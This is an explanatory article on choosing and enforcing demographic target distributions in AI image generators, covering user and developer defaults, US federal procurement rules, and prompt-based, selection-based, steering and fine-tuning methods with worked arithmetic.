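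The settings still contain decisions that the user didn't make. Parity covers nine age groups, the youngest aged 0 to 2, so taken literally it means that one in nine pictures of a CEO should show a toddler. In a case study based on one of the interviews, a designer wanted pictures of a child doing a science experiment, but with parity applied, one of the children became an older woman. She got closer to what she wanted by selecting ages 3 to 9 herself. Several participants asked for more categories, such as body type or wealth, while another pointed out that the list could be endless.

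None of the four settings accounts for the period in the prompt. If a user asks for "a farmer in the 18th century" and selects US demographics, the tool will aim for the makeup of today's US population. Users who know the history well could enter suitable groups by hand, but most people would need the tool to suggest a base rate. Users may also not realize that their prompt leaves the period unclear. One participant expected old photographs from the prompt "photo of a person in a pasture" and was surprised to see modern people.

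Users could also misuse this control. One participant feared that people would make demeaning pictures of minorities, and another that companies would make their workforce look more diverse than it is. Because of this risk, De Simone and colleagues limited the slider to the range between the usual output and parity, but they left absolute editing open so that people could express their own views. The main weakness of leaving the choice entirely to users is that the harm can fall on other people, as in both participants' examples.

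### The developer's default

Someone who types a prompt without changing any settings gets the developer's default. Developers can't avoid choosing a default by leaving the model alone, since an unadjusted model has its own lopsided demographic distribution. A participant in the DiffusionWorldViewer study made the same point, saying "a non-choice is a choice".

A developer has some advantages over an individual user in setting the default. It can look across many requests and notice that a small group never appears. It can also pay historians to research common historical prompts, which no user would do for one picture. But it has a commercial interest in avoiding complaints, and nobody elected it to choose for users in different countries.

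After the Gemini episode, Google's stated policy was to show a range of people for open requests and to be accurate for historical ones. The distinction is sensible, but the policy doesn't set target shares for demographic groups. Users also can't tell from it whether "a farmer in the 18th century" counts as open or historical, or which regions the model would draw on.

Richter and colleagues ask designers to disclose their value judgments when they depart from users' expectations. Designers who follow those expectations should do the same, because choosing to match what people believe about firefighters, for example, is also a value judgment. A useful disclosure would include the demographic groups, the target for each kind of prompt, the source of any statistics, and how far the pictures can differ from the target before the developer considers it a fault. Critics could then dispute the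 target directly instead of guessing it from a few pictures posted online.

### The US government as a buyer

The US government has influenced these choices through the software it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). According to the order, a major AI model changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when asked for pictures of them, because its training put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. The order doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links the passage to Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine in 2024.

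The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favor of dogmas "such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

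The order's leading example is about pictures, but its binding rule covers only models that generate "natural-language responses", so the rule doesn't clearly apply to a separate image generator. The order also says that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market, so it sets no default for ordinary users.

The order's treatment of demographic targets is ambiguous. It defines DEI to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Read literally, this could cover a developer who raises the share of women among generated scientists from 10 percent to the 48 percent in US labor statistics. But that change makes the pictures more accurate, which the truth-seeking principle seems to favor. The exception for judgments that users can see may also protect a developer who publishes its target, but only under the neutrality principle. A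 picture of the Founding Fathers that followed a published target of equal shares would still be historically inaccurate.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo on how to apply the order. The memo requires compliance terms in new contracts for language models and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. It repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must request basic documents from vendors and may also ask for the instructions given to a model and the results of bias tests. For image tools, agencies only have to use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to require. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

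Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a particular problem for demographic bias, because the same images can pass or fail depending on which target distribution the vendor chooses.

Agencies have since applied the policy in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, contains a contract clause that covers AI systems in general as well as language models, so it could apply to image generators. Contractors must test for systematic "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias" and correct serious cases at their own expense, or the department can withhold payment. The clause doesn't define an unbiased demographic mix, so a contractor could test against equal shares, workforce statistics or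 something else, if the department approves the tests.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, took a softer approach. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, its final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately. The quoted passage uses "accuracy" where the executive order uses "historical accuracy". The government can still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" itself.

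The GSA issued the clause on September 28, 2026, effective October 19. It applies only when a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data (Legal 500, *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026). It could therefore cover a chatbot that also makes pictures, but probably not a simple image generator. Some commenters on earlier drafts were relieved but still had concerns about how the clause would work in practice (Will, *'Hallelujah'*, 2026).

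The Defense Department has kept the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported the department's new guidance on October 23. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors may have to respond within 15 business days to a written notice about a suspect output, although officials can adapt the terms to each purchase.

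These rules would be easiest to apply to a group like the Founding Fathers, where anyone can check who was there. For cowboys in the 1870s, an official would have to decide whether a set of images with 4 percent or 25 percent Black cowboys was accurate, and historians have published both figures. The order also requires acknowledging uncertainty, which suggests a better response than picking one number. The chatbot that delivers the images can add a sentence explaining that the estimates differ, since a picture can't express a range.

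## Enforcing a target through prompts, sampling and selection

Once a developer has chosen a target, several methods can make the pictures match it without altering the image model. They change the prompts or choose among the finished pictures, so they also work with commercial models whose internals users can't reach.

These methods share one identity. For a prompt c, a demographic group a and an image x,

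P(x|c) = Σ P(a|c) P(x|c, a)

where the sum runs over all the groups. In an unadjusted model, P(a|c) is the model's own lopsided distribution. The software replaces it with the target q. It draws a group from q, then requests a picture of that group with a subgroup prompt such as "a doctor with dark skin". If the model always draws the group that the prompt names, the shares will match q in the long run. For a historical prompt, the software can draw a setting first, such as 18th-century Bengal, and then a group that lived there.

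A diversity instruction such as "from diverse racial groups" doesn't specify each group's share. Fact-Augmented Intervention gives the model facts about who took part in an event, but doesn't specify shares either. Even putting the shares in the prompt may not help, because the model generates each picture independently and has to make the random choice itself. Jiang and colleagues prompted HiDream to pick one of 16 combinations of gender, age and race, each with equal probability, and draw that person. Only 5 of the 16 appeared in 1,000 headshots. All five were women, and none was White. When software made the random choice and named the combination in the prompt, all 16 appeared.

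### Target-based prompting

The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* turns a target into pictures in six steps:

1. The user chooses a goal, such as equal shares, the statistics of a country or a custom distribution.
2. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) identifies the role in the prompt and the demographic attributes that matter for it, then looks for the shares. It returns them with sources and a confidence score, and the software saves all of this in a log.
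3. If the confidence is too low or no statistics exist, the software uses equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale from dermatology that runs from very light to very dark.
4. The language model writes one subgroup prompt for each group.
5. The software divides a budget of N pictures among these prompts, so that group i gets Nᵢ ≈ qᵢN pictures, rounded to a whole number.
6. Other software estimates the skin type of each generated face from its color and compares the results with the target.

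The paper illustrates the second step with "a doctor", for which the language model returns 55.2 percent White, 19.7 percent Asian, 5.8 percent Black and 19.3 percent other, with a confidence of 0.82. For a budget of 50 pictures, these shares come to 27.6, 9.85, 2.9 and 9.65 pictures, which round to 28, 10, 3 and 10. That makes 51 pictures, one more than the budget. The usual remedy is to round every number down and give the leftover pictures to the groups with the largest fractional parts, which results in 27, 10, 3 and 10.

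The White share in this example is about 10 percentage points below the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for US physicians. A reader of the log would have to open the listed source to see whether it counts a different population.

The researchers tested 30 occupations and six other prompts, such as "a smiling person". For each occupation they compared 50 ordinary pictures with 50 generated with a target of equal shares. They merged the six skin types into light, medium and dark and calculated the squared error, which can't exceed 0.67 for three equal targets. The table gives the errors for their main model, Realistic Vision, a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion.

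| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 | 0.378 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| Target-based prompting | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.030 |

Target-based prompting reduced the average error from 0.129 to 0.030, but the shares were still noticeably unequal. An error of 0.030 would result, for example, if about 47 percent of the faces had one skin tone and about 26 percent had each of the other two. The method also reduced the error on three other models, from 0.147 to 0.013 on SDXL Turbo, from 0.039 to 0.012 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.029 to 0.007 on DALL-E 2.

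The starting error of 0.179 for high-status jobs looks too low. The paper reports that at least 69 percent of the unadjusted faces for these jobs were light and fewer than 2 percent were dark, which would give an error of at least 0.227. The method may therefore have reduced the error slightly more than the table shows.

### Uneven responses to skin-tone words

EntiGen, which adds a diversity instruction to the prompt, and ITI-GEN, which learns an addition to the prompt from reference pictures of each group, both did worse than using no method. With EntiGen, between 77 and 93 percent of the faces had dark skin, depending on the status of the job. *Who Defines Fairness?* attributes this to captions in the training data, which often mention dark skin but seldom mention light skin, because people treat it as the default. As a result, models respond strongly to words for dark skin and hardly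 at all to words for light skin.

An experiment with DALL-E 3 fits this explanation. Bonna and colleagues set a target heavily skewed towards light skin, but the model produced none of the four palest of the ten Monk tones, though they used only 50 pictures. The problem may be specific to skin tone, since EntiGen came close to equal shares of women and men in the test with the ENIAC programmers.

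Subgroup prompts contain the same words, so uneven responses to those words should also affect target-based prompting. Dividing the budget sets how many pictures of each group the software requests, but the model may produce a different number. On Realistic Vision, the largest remaining error was for low-status jobs. The model draws dark skin most often for these jobs by default, so they depend most on the words for light skin, which have a weaker effect.

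The paper calculates this error only against skin-tone targets. For targets based on ethnicity statistics, it reports only that skin tones shifted in the expected direction as the researchers made the target more skewed. They didn't measure ethnicity because they say nobody can reliably read it from a face, so the results don't show whether a target of 5.8 percent Black doctors produces 5.8 percent. Developers would need this result most, because historical base rates usually concern ethnicity or gender.

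The fallback to equal skin tones also suits some prompts much better than others. It worked well for "a person suspected of a crime" and "a person with a criminal record", where each of the six skin types came within about two percentage points of an equal 16.7 percent share. None of the 36 test prompts names a past period, but a historical prompt can trigger the fallback just because nobody kept records. If the language model had no figures for Swedish farmers in 1750, for example, the software would give a third of them the two darkest skin types. A better fallback for historical prompts would be a rough range from a historian, or no adjustment.

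### Keeping a running count

In DebiasPI, a method by Bonna and colleagues, the user lists the groups and the number of pictures wanted of each. The image model chooses a group for each new picture, rather than having one assigned in advance, and the software subtracts one from that group's number. When a number reaches zero, the software instructs the model to stop choosing that group. The process ends when every number is zero.

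The researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributes, again using DALL-E 3 and the headlines about career success.

| Instruction to DALL-E 3 | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|
| Headline only | 98.5% |
| List of two genders to choose from | 71% |
| List with a target of 50% each | 56% |
| Target of 50% each with a running count | 50% |

Most of the improvement came before the software started counting. A model that chose between two options with equal probability would miss an even split by 6 points or more in about one of every ten sets of 200 pictures, so the 56 percent result is weak evidence that DALL-E 3 can't follow a simple target. The results for the nine racial groups are stronger evidence that counting helps. A plain list of the groups produced ten Black people and one Pacific Islander in 50 pictures, while a running count with equal targets produced five or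 six people from each group.

Rounding probably explains why DebiasPI produced only 40 pictures of White people out of 50 when the target was 90 percent, or 45. The paper describes this match as exact. The target left five pictures for the other eight groups, or 0.625 each. Giving every group at least one picture takes eight, and DebiasPI gave them ten in total. Rounding small shares up makes a set more varied than its target, while rounding them down to zero leaves small groups out.

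A running count also affects the order of the pictures. The early ones follow the model's defaults, and the later ones correct for them to meet the target. In the test with nine races, DALL-E 3 had generated all six of its Black people by the 35th picture. A user who stops early gets a set closer to the model's default than to the target. For 50 cowboys with a 2 percent target for Black men, a model that tends to generate White cowboys might well generate the single Black one last.

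Bonna and colleagues suggest dividing a large set into smaller ones with the same proportions, so that the numbers reach zero sooner. This works for equal shares of two genders but not for the cowboys, because 2 percent of a set of ten is less than one person.

The count is only as accurate as the labels. DebiasPI can use the image model's own label for the group it drew, or it can use an attribute classifier. If DALL-E 3 labels a person as pale but draws one with medium-brown skin, the first option lowers the count for pale people and does not detect the error.

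### Finding the attributes that need a target

DebiasPI lets the user decide which attributes matter. Target-based prompting and *FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) leave this to a language model. In FairT2I, the language model reads the prompt and lists attributes that the image model is likely to fill in with a bias, along with their possible values. Software then draws a value for each attribute and adds it to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary".

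The probabilities come from a formula with an adjustable "temperature", T:

P(a|c) = exp(s(c, a)/T) / Σ exp(s(c, b)/T)

The score s(c, a) measures how strongly group a is associated with the prompt, and the sum runs over all groups b. If a developer sets each group's score to the logarithm of its share in employment statistics, the group's probability is proportional to that share raised to the power 1/T. A temperature of 1 reproduces the statistics, and a higher temperature moves the target towards equal shares. The table shows the resulting targets for one group and everyone else.

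| Temperature | Group with a real share of 10% | Group with a real share of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 37% | 27% |
| Very high | 50% | 50% |

The formula lets a developer set a compromise between statistics and equal shares with one number. It could also use a historical base rate. A group with a share of zero stays at zero at every temperature because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the signers of the Declaration of Independence would all remain White men. Small groups that were present would grow quickly. For example, a temperature of 2 would raise the share of Black cowboys from 2 percent to 12.5 percent.

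Sakurai and Sato describe the employment-based target but used only equal shares in their 2025 experiments, so the experiments do not show how closely the pictures would follow employment statistics. Sakurai, Koyama and Sato (2026) published the method, still called *FairT2I*, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

For the equal-shares tests, 20 people rated sets of nine Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures on a five-point scale. For occupations, the average diversity rating rose from 2.79 to 3.92 when GPT-4o chose the attributes, while the rating for how well the pictures reflected the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79. Image quality hardly changed.

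Sakurai and Sato also generated 210 pictures of a CEO with each version and compared them with reference portraits of 54 combinations of ethnicity and gender. White and "Caucasian" men made up 85.7 percent of the unadjusted pictures and 24.3 percent of those made with GPT-4o. No single combination exceeded 13.8 percent in the GPT-4o set, but that figure makes the set look more even than it was, because "White man" and "Caucasian man" were separate labels.

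The results depend on which genders the language model lists. For most of the 131 occupations, GPT-4o listed three, so an equal split gives women a third. DeepSeek-V3, the other language model tested, usually listed two, and for 35 occupations it listed only one. If the list contains only "female", every draw is female and the software enforces the stereotype.

Something like this seems to have happened with "nurse". DeepSeek-V3 changed the gender balance little in Sakurai and Sato's detailed counts, although they say it overcorrected by favoring women. At least 94 percent of the nurses matched portraits of women both with DeepSeek-V3 and without any method. The main change was in ethnicity, with the share that matched multiracial women rising from 9.5 to 49 percent. With GPT-4o, at least 45 percent of the nurses matched portraits of men.

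A list can also be too long. For the prompt "inspiration", GPT-4o listed gender, race, age and profession, among other attributes, and the resulting pictures no longer reflected the prompt. Sakurai and Sato blame the example in GPT-4o's instructions, which included several of these attributes. The same example gives seven racial labels. If GPT-4o copied them for "a knight holding a long sword", a prompt from the paper's illustrations, six out of seven knights would not be White, whatever period the user had in mind. The method does not check whether the prompt's setting rules out a value.

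### When pictures don't follow their prompts

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a subgroup prompt always works. The compliance rate measures how often it does. Suppose the target for women is 10 percent, 97 percent of women's prompts produce a woman, and 99 percent of men's prompts produce a man. The observed share of women is then

0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.097 + 0.009 = 0.106, or 10.6%

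The men's prompts have the higher compliance rate but cause the larger error, because there are nine times as many of them. In 1,000 pictures, three of the women's prompts fail to produce a woman, while nine of the men's prompts produce one. A developer who knows both compliance rates can correct for this by requesting women in 9.4 percent of pictures, which would result in women in 10 percent.

Changing the prompt cannot guarantee a target of zero. If every prompt asks for a man and 1 percent of the pictures still show a woman, a set of 50 has a 39 percent chance of including at least one picture of a woman. For a group known to have been all male, such as the signers of the Declaration of Independence, someone has to check the finished pictures.

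A low compliance rate for one group can make even an ordinary target impossible to reach through prompts alone. Suppose the target is half light skin and half dark skin. Prompts for dark skin work 98 percent of the time, but prompts for light skin work only 40 percent of the time and otherwise produce dark skin. Splitting the requests evenly gives 79 percent dark-skinned people, and requesting light skin in every picture still gives 60 percent. The software could correct this by generating extra pictures and discarding some of those that show dark skin. Developers should report the compliance rate for each group, because the average of 69 percent would hide the cause.

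### Selecting from a labeled pool

Jiang and colleagues developed this approach into a method that works for any target and any image model. To return m pictures, the software draws m groups at random from the target q. It then generates and labels pictures until it has enough from each group drawn, and returns a random selection that matches the drawn groups. The method doesn't require knowing in advance how often the model generates each group.

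One advantage of selection over rewriting prompts is that, if the pool comes from the user's original prompt, the women in the final set look as the model would have drawn them anyway. A prompt that names a subgroup may also change the clothes, the background or the expression. In a historical picture, for example, a word added to change a farmer's skin tone could also change the setting to another continent. The tests in *Who Defines Fairness?* did not measure these side effects.

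The main cost is the number of discarded pictures. To return a single picture, the method generates on average

Σ qᵢ / pᵢ

pictures, where pᵢ is how often the model produces group i. With a target of 10 percent women and a model that draws women 1 percent of the time, this is 0.10/0.01 + 0.90/0.99, or about 10.9. The cost is 2 even if the model already matches the target, because the software commits to a group before it sees any picture.

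For larger sets, Jiang and colleagues prove that any method that matches the target exactly by selection must generate at least m × qᵢ/pᵢ pictures on average. Here m is the number of pictures in the set, and qᵢ and pᵢ are the target share and the model's share for the group with the largest ratio. If a set of 50 cowboys has a target of 2 percent Black men and the model draws one Black cowboy in 1,000, the minimum is 50 × 0.02/0.001, or 1,000 pictures. If the model never draws one, selection cannot meet the target. Selection from ordinary prompts therefore requires the most pictures when the model rarely draws a group relative to its target, and few extra pictures when it only has to remove an occasional error. If 95 percent of a model's pictures of the signers showed only White men, the software would need to generate about 1.05 pictures for each one it kept.

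Two changes reduce the number of pictures the software has to generate. It can stop before the match is exact, either at a chosen tolerance or after a fixed number of pictures. In one simulation with eight groups, generating about twice as many pictures as the method returned was enough to remove most of the gap. The software can also use subgroup prompts to fill the pool, which makes rare groups more common before selection.

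Jiang and colleagues combined both changes in an experiment with equal shares for their 16 combinations. They built pools of 1,000 headshots from subgroup prompts, labeled them with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and simulated returning 50 pictures from up to 500 generated ones. The remaining KL divergence, divided by the number of pictures returned, was below 0.00015 for all three image models. HiDream and Qwen needed about 3.1 generated pictures per picture returned, and Flux needed 5.1.

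Tripling the number of pictures may not be worthwhile for headshots. HiDream's compliance rate was 97.4 percent, so random draws with subgroup prompts alone would on average leave the shares within a total variation distance of 0.026 of the target.

Group photographs need selection far more. When prompts specified the composition of a group of three, only 21.9 percent of HiDream's pictures matched the request, but 62.4 percent showed one of the eight permitted compositions. If a picture shows a permitted composition other than the one requested, the software can still count it towards the composition it shows. Reaching a close match required generating about 12 pictures for each one returned. A developer who wants trail crews with historically plausible leaders should likewise expect to generate many more pictures than are returned.

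Selection corrects the image model's errors but not the labeler's. Jiang and colleagues suggest adjusting the target for known labeling errors. Suppose 97 percent of the pictures labeled as women show women, and so do 2 percent of those labeled as men. To get 10 percent women, the software should select a share u of pictures labeled as women such that

0.97u + 0.02(1 − u) = 0.10

which gives u = 8.4 percent. The lowest share it can reach is 2 percent, by selecting only pictures labeled as men. An all-male target is therefore out of reach without a better labeler or a person who looks at the pictures.

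### Quotas and random draws

The methods differ in how they convert q into a whole number of people from each group. Target-based prompting and DebiasPI use quotas, while FairT2I and Jiang and colleagues' method draw groups at random. A third option combines the two by giving each group the whole-number part of its quota and assigning the leftover places at random, in proportion to the fractional parts of the quotas. The table compares the three for a target of 10 percent women, assuming perfect compliance.

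| Pictures requested | Rounded quota | Random draw for each picture | Quota with random rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never a woman | A woman in 10% of requests | A woman in 10% of requests |
| 4 | Never a woman | At least one woman in 34% of sets | Exactly one woman in 40% of sets |
| 50 | Always 5 women | 3 to 7 women in 77% of sets | Always 5 women |

A rounded quota leaves out the minority when the user requests a single picture, as in the cowboy example, but it is usually what the user wants for a set of 50. A publisher who commissions 50 illustrations will print only that set, so other sets can't make up for an imbalance in it. Random rounding works in both cases because it keeps the average on target for sets of any size, with as little variation between sets as possible.

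Quotas can give misleading results in studies that compare the people in a set with each other. Jiang and colleagues give the example of face recognition software, which tends to confuse people from the same group. In a set of 50 people drawn at random from 16 equal groups, 6.25 percent of pairs belong to the same group on average. A quota allows only three or four people per group, which reduces this to 4.4 percent. On HiDream's pictures, the software would wrongly match 6.4 percent of pairs under random draws but matched only 4.7 percent under a quota, which made it look more reliable than it was. Jiang and colleagues' selection method, which imitates random draws, gave 6.1 percent.

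In the same test, the recognition software classified two HiDream faces from the same group as the same person 94.7 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for Flux. A set of HiDream images could therefore match its target distribution exactly and still show nearly the same person in every image of an older Black woman.

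## Enforcing a target inside the model

The methods described so far change an image model's inputs or select among its outputs. Other methods work on the model itself, either by steering it during generation or by retraining it. A company can use these methods on its own model, and so can anyone who downloads an open one, but customers of a closed commercial service can't.

At each step of generation, a diffusion model's denoising network estimates the noise in the current image so that the software can remove part of it. The prompt influences every estimate through its embedding, which is the set of numbers that the text encoder produces, and through cross-attention layers, which link the words to regions of the picture. A method can intervene in the noise estimate, the cross-attention layers, the embedding, or the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. It usually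 has to intervene in the early steps. When Kim and colleagues changed the embedding early, the whole picture changed, while later changes mostly affected local details.

### Fair Diffusion and its lookup table

Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with a lookup table of concepts that the model tends to depict in a biased way, such as certain occupations. If the prompt contains one of them, the software randomly picks a direction for the edit, such as "more female" or "more male". It then adjusts the noise estimate. In simplified form, steering towards a woman means using

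estimate(prompt) + s × [estimate("female person") − estimate("male person")]

where s sets the strength of the edit. Swapping the two terms in brackets steers towards a man.

The probability used in the random choice sets the target. If the software picks "more female" with probability 0.5, the target is 50 percent women, and with probability 0.1 it is 10 percent. Because the software chooses separately for each picture, the method also works for a user who wants only one picture.

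Shen and colleagues object that the method does nothing for unlisted occupations. This is partly an advantage for historical prompts, because the method leaves prompts outside the table unchanged. But a table that lists "judge" or "soldier" will also match "an English judge in the 18th century" and "a German soldier in 1943", unless someone adds a check on the rest of the prompt.

### Guiding a whole batch

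*Balancing Act* (2024), by Parihar and colleagues, replaces the random choice with a target mix of groups for a whole batch of pictures. Partway through generation, a small extra network estimates the batch's current mix from the model's internal signals. The software then adjusts all the pictures together to bring the mix closer to the target.

Gaintseva and colleagues criticize this approach because it can't correct a single picture, relies on an outside estimate of each person's attributes, and is sensitive to the strength of the guidance. A batch average can also match the target without producing the intended mix of people. If the software averages probabilities, four faces that each look half male and half female match a 50 percent target as well as two women and two men do. Small shares are also hard to meet, as they are with quotas in small sets.

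### EquiSteer

Gaintseva and colleagues' own method, EquiSteer, again chooses a group for each picture, but it intervenes in the cross-attention layers. The researchers first run pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach", and record how the layers' signals differ. They use 126 pairs for gender and 210 for each racial group. This gives them a set of "steering vectors", each pointing towards one group.

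When a user enters a prompt, a gate measures how strongly the signals inside the model already point towards each group. If any measurement is above a threshold, the software treats the prompt as specifying the attribute and makes no change. Otherwise it draws a group at random, removes the existing signal for all groups, and adds the vector for the chosen group at the strength typical of prompts that name that group explicitly.

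Gaintseva and colleagues tested these parts separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The average gender gap was 0.165 when they only added the vector and 0.095 when they also removed the existing signal. Without the gate, however, the second version sometimes overrode users' requests, and only about 73 percent of the pictures from prompts for a man showed a man. With the gate, more than 99 percent did, and the gap for neutral prompts was 0.051.

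That last gap, the paper's main result for this model, comes from 1,000 pictures per profession. In a separate test of the threshold, with the same prompts and default setting but only 100 pictures per profession, the gap was 0.253. Even a perfectly balanced model would show a gap of about 0.04 with 100 pictures, so the smaller sample can't account for the difference. The gap for the default prompts on SDXL also varied between tests, from 0.075 in one to 0.239 in another. EquiSteer reduced the gender gap in all four tests, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

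The measurements for race have a different problem. Most of them rely on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. To check the labels, the researchers had two people label 600 pictures without telling them which ones EquiSteer had changed. GPT-4o's race labels matched theirs much better than CLIP's did, so the researchers used GPT-4o to test CLIP on a larger set. Of the faces GPT-4o labeled White, CLIP recognized only 26 percent in pictures from SDXL and 5 percent in pictures from a newer model, SANA. The table shows the racial shares for SDXL, averaged over the two people's labels, with 50 pictures per row.

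| | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Latino | Mean deviation from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 68% | 3% | 3% | 8% | 18% | 0.192 |
| EquiSteer | 16% | 32% | 20% | 24% | 9% | 0.063 |

The mean deviation fell by two thirds, from 0.192 to 0.063. With only 50 pictures, a model that matched the target exactly would still average about 0.045, so the remaining deviation is small. But the Latino share moved away from its target, falling from 18 to 9 percent. On SANA, the mean deviation for race fell from 0.198 to 0.044.

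The same labels show that gender balance got worse. The share of women fell from 42 to 39 percent on SDXL, which could be chance, and from 36 to 24 percent on SANA, which is less likely to be. Classifier error can't explain the SANA result, because both people agreed with CLIP on every picture in that part of the test. These figures combine eight professions, so an unadjusted model can look fairly balanced overall if it mostly draws CEOs as men and nurses as women. But a method that produced equal shares in each profession should not leave women at 24 percent overall.

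### Text Embedding Steering

Kim and colleagues' method, Text Embedding Steering, adjusts the prompt's embedding instead. From about 10 percent of the way through generation to the halfway point, the software repeatedly estimates what the finished picture will look like. CLIP compares each estimate with descriptions such as "a male person" and "a female person", and the software changes the embedding slightly to move the picture towards the assigned group. Two other terms in the calculation keep the picture close to the original prompt, so that a doctor still looks like a doctor.

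The software assigns pictures to groups by quota. It first makes a quick, rough preview of each picture and uses CLIP to rank the previews by how male or female they look. For equal shares, it assigns half of them to each gender. The pictures that already look most female become the women, which keeps the changes small. The same procedure could implement a skewed target by assigning the top-ranked picture in a set of 50 to a group with a 2 percent share. It can't set a share for a single picture, because it needs several pictures to rank.

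Kim and colleagues tested the method on six professions. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it reduced an imbalance score (0 means equal shares) from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. They labeled the finished pictures with a separate classifier, so the method could not score well merely by producing pictures that CLIP would label as balanced. The race result still calls for caution, because this method also uses CLIP to choose which pictures to change, and CLIP had trouble recognizing White faces in the EquiSteer tests.

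The main drawback is slower generation. On the researchers' hardware, a picture took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2 and needed almost three times as much memory. For a single portrait, using a subgroup prompt or selecting from a pool of ordinary pictures would often be faster.

### Training towards a target

Steering repeats the work for every picture. Fine-tuning does it once, by continuing a model's training until its ordinary output matches the target. Shen and colleagues made this possible for any chosen distribution with their "distributional alignment loss", a number that training tries to reduce. For gender, each round of training works as follows:

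1. The model generates a batch of pictures from one prompt.
2. A classifier estimates the probability that each face belongs to each group.
3. The software assigns a target group to each picture, so that the batch matches the target distribution at the least total cost. The cost is the distance between the classifier's probabilities and the assigned groups.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the classifier more likely to see the assigned group in each picture. Other terms penalize unrelated changes to the picture and unrealistic faces.

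Suppose the classifier gives four faces probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 of being female, and the target is 50 percent women. With a fixed split of two women and two men, the cheapest assignment makes the 0.9 and 0.3 faces female. Leaving out a constant factor, the cost is

(1 − 0.9) + (1 − 0.3) + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.1

Choosing the 0.2 face instead of the 0.3 face would give a loss of 1.3. Training would push the 0.3 face towards female and make the other three more clearly male or female.

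For a set of four pictures, the published method goes through every possible random draw of four genders, finds the assignment of genders to pictures that requires the least change for each draw, and averages the results. It does this instead of using a fixed split because a random set of four people often doesn't contain exactly two women. A picture affects training only if one gender is its target in at least 80 percent of the draws.

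| Probability of being female | Target with a fixed split | Share of random draws in which the target is female | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Female | 15/16 = 94% | Pushed towards female |
| 0.3 | Female | 11/16 = 69% | None |
| 0.2 | Male | 5/16 = 31% | None |
| 0.1 | Male | 1/16 = 6% | Pushed towards male |

In a very small batch, the alignment loss wouldn't change the apparent gender of any face. Shen and colleagues used batches of 24, in which the ten most female-looking faces get a female target, the ten most male-looking get a male target, and the middle four don't affect the loss. If only four of the 24 faces looked female at first, training would push six others toward looking female.

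Under the 80 percent rule, training could reduce the share of a rare group but never raise it. For race, the batches contained 32 pictures. With a target of 2 percent Black people, a random draw of 32 includes at least one Black person only 48 percent of the time, so no picture would ever count as a confident target for that group. The same is true of any target below about 5 percent. A developer could avoid this with larger batches, which need more memory, or a lower threshold, which makes training noisier.

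### What the trained model produces

Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. The average difference between the shares of men and women fell from 67 to 23 percentage points, which is roughly a change from an 83–17 split to a 62–38 split. With 60 pictures per prompt, a perfectly balanced model would still show an average difference of about 10 points by chance. A version trained on gender and race together reduced the gender difference to 16 points. Each training run took about two days on eight high-end processors, but the finished model doesn't have to be steered each time it generates a picture.

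For the target of 75 percent young and 25 percent old people mentioned earlier, they set the dividing line at about age 39. They applied the target within each combination of gender and race, so that the model couldn't meet it by making all the White women young and all the Black men old. After training, an average of 24.8 percent of the people looked old. The original model already averaged 20.2 percent, but its share varied widely between occupations, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. For instance, it always showed senators as old. Training reduced the standard deviation to 9 points, which is stronger evidence of control than the average.

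A model can also learn to meet the target according to the classifier but not according to people. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the denoising network, the classifier labeled some faces as one gender although they looked like the other to a person. The researchers therefore recommend changing the parts that process language, such as the text encoder.

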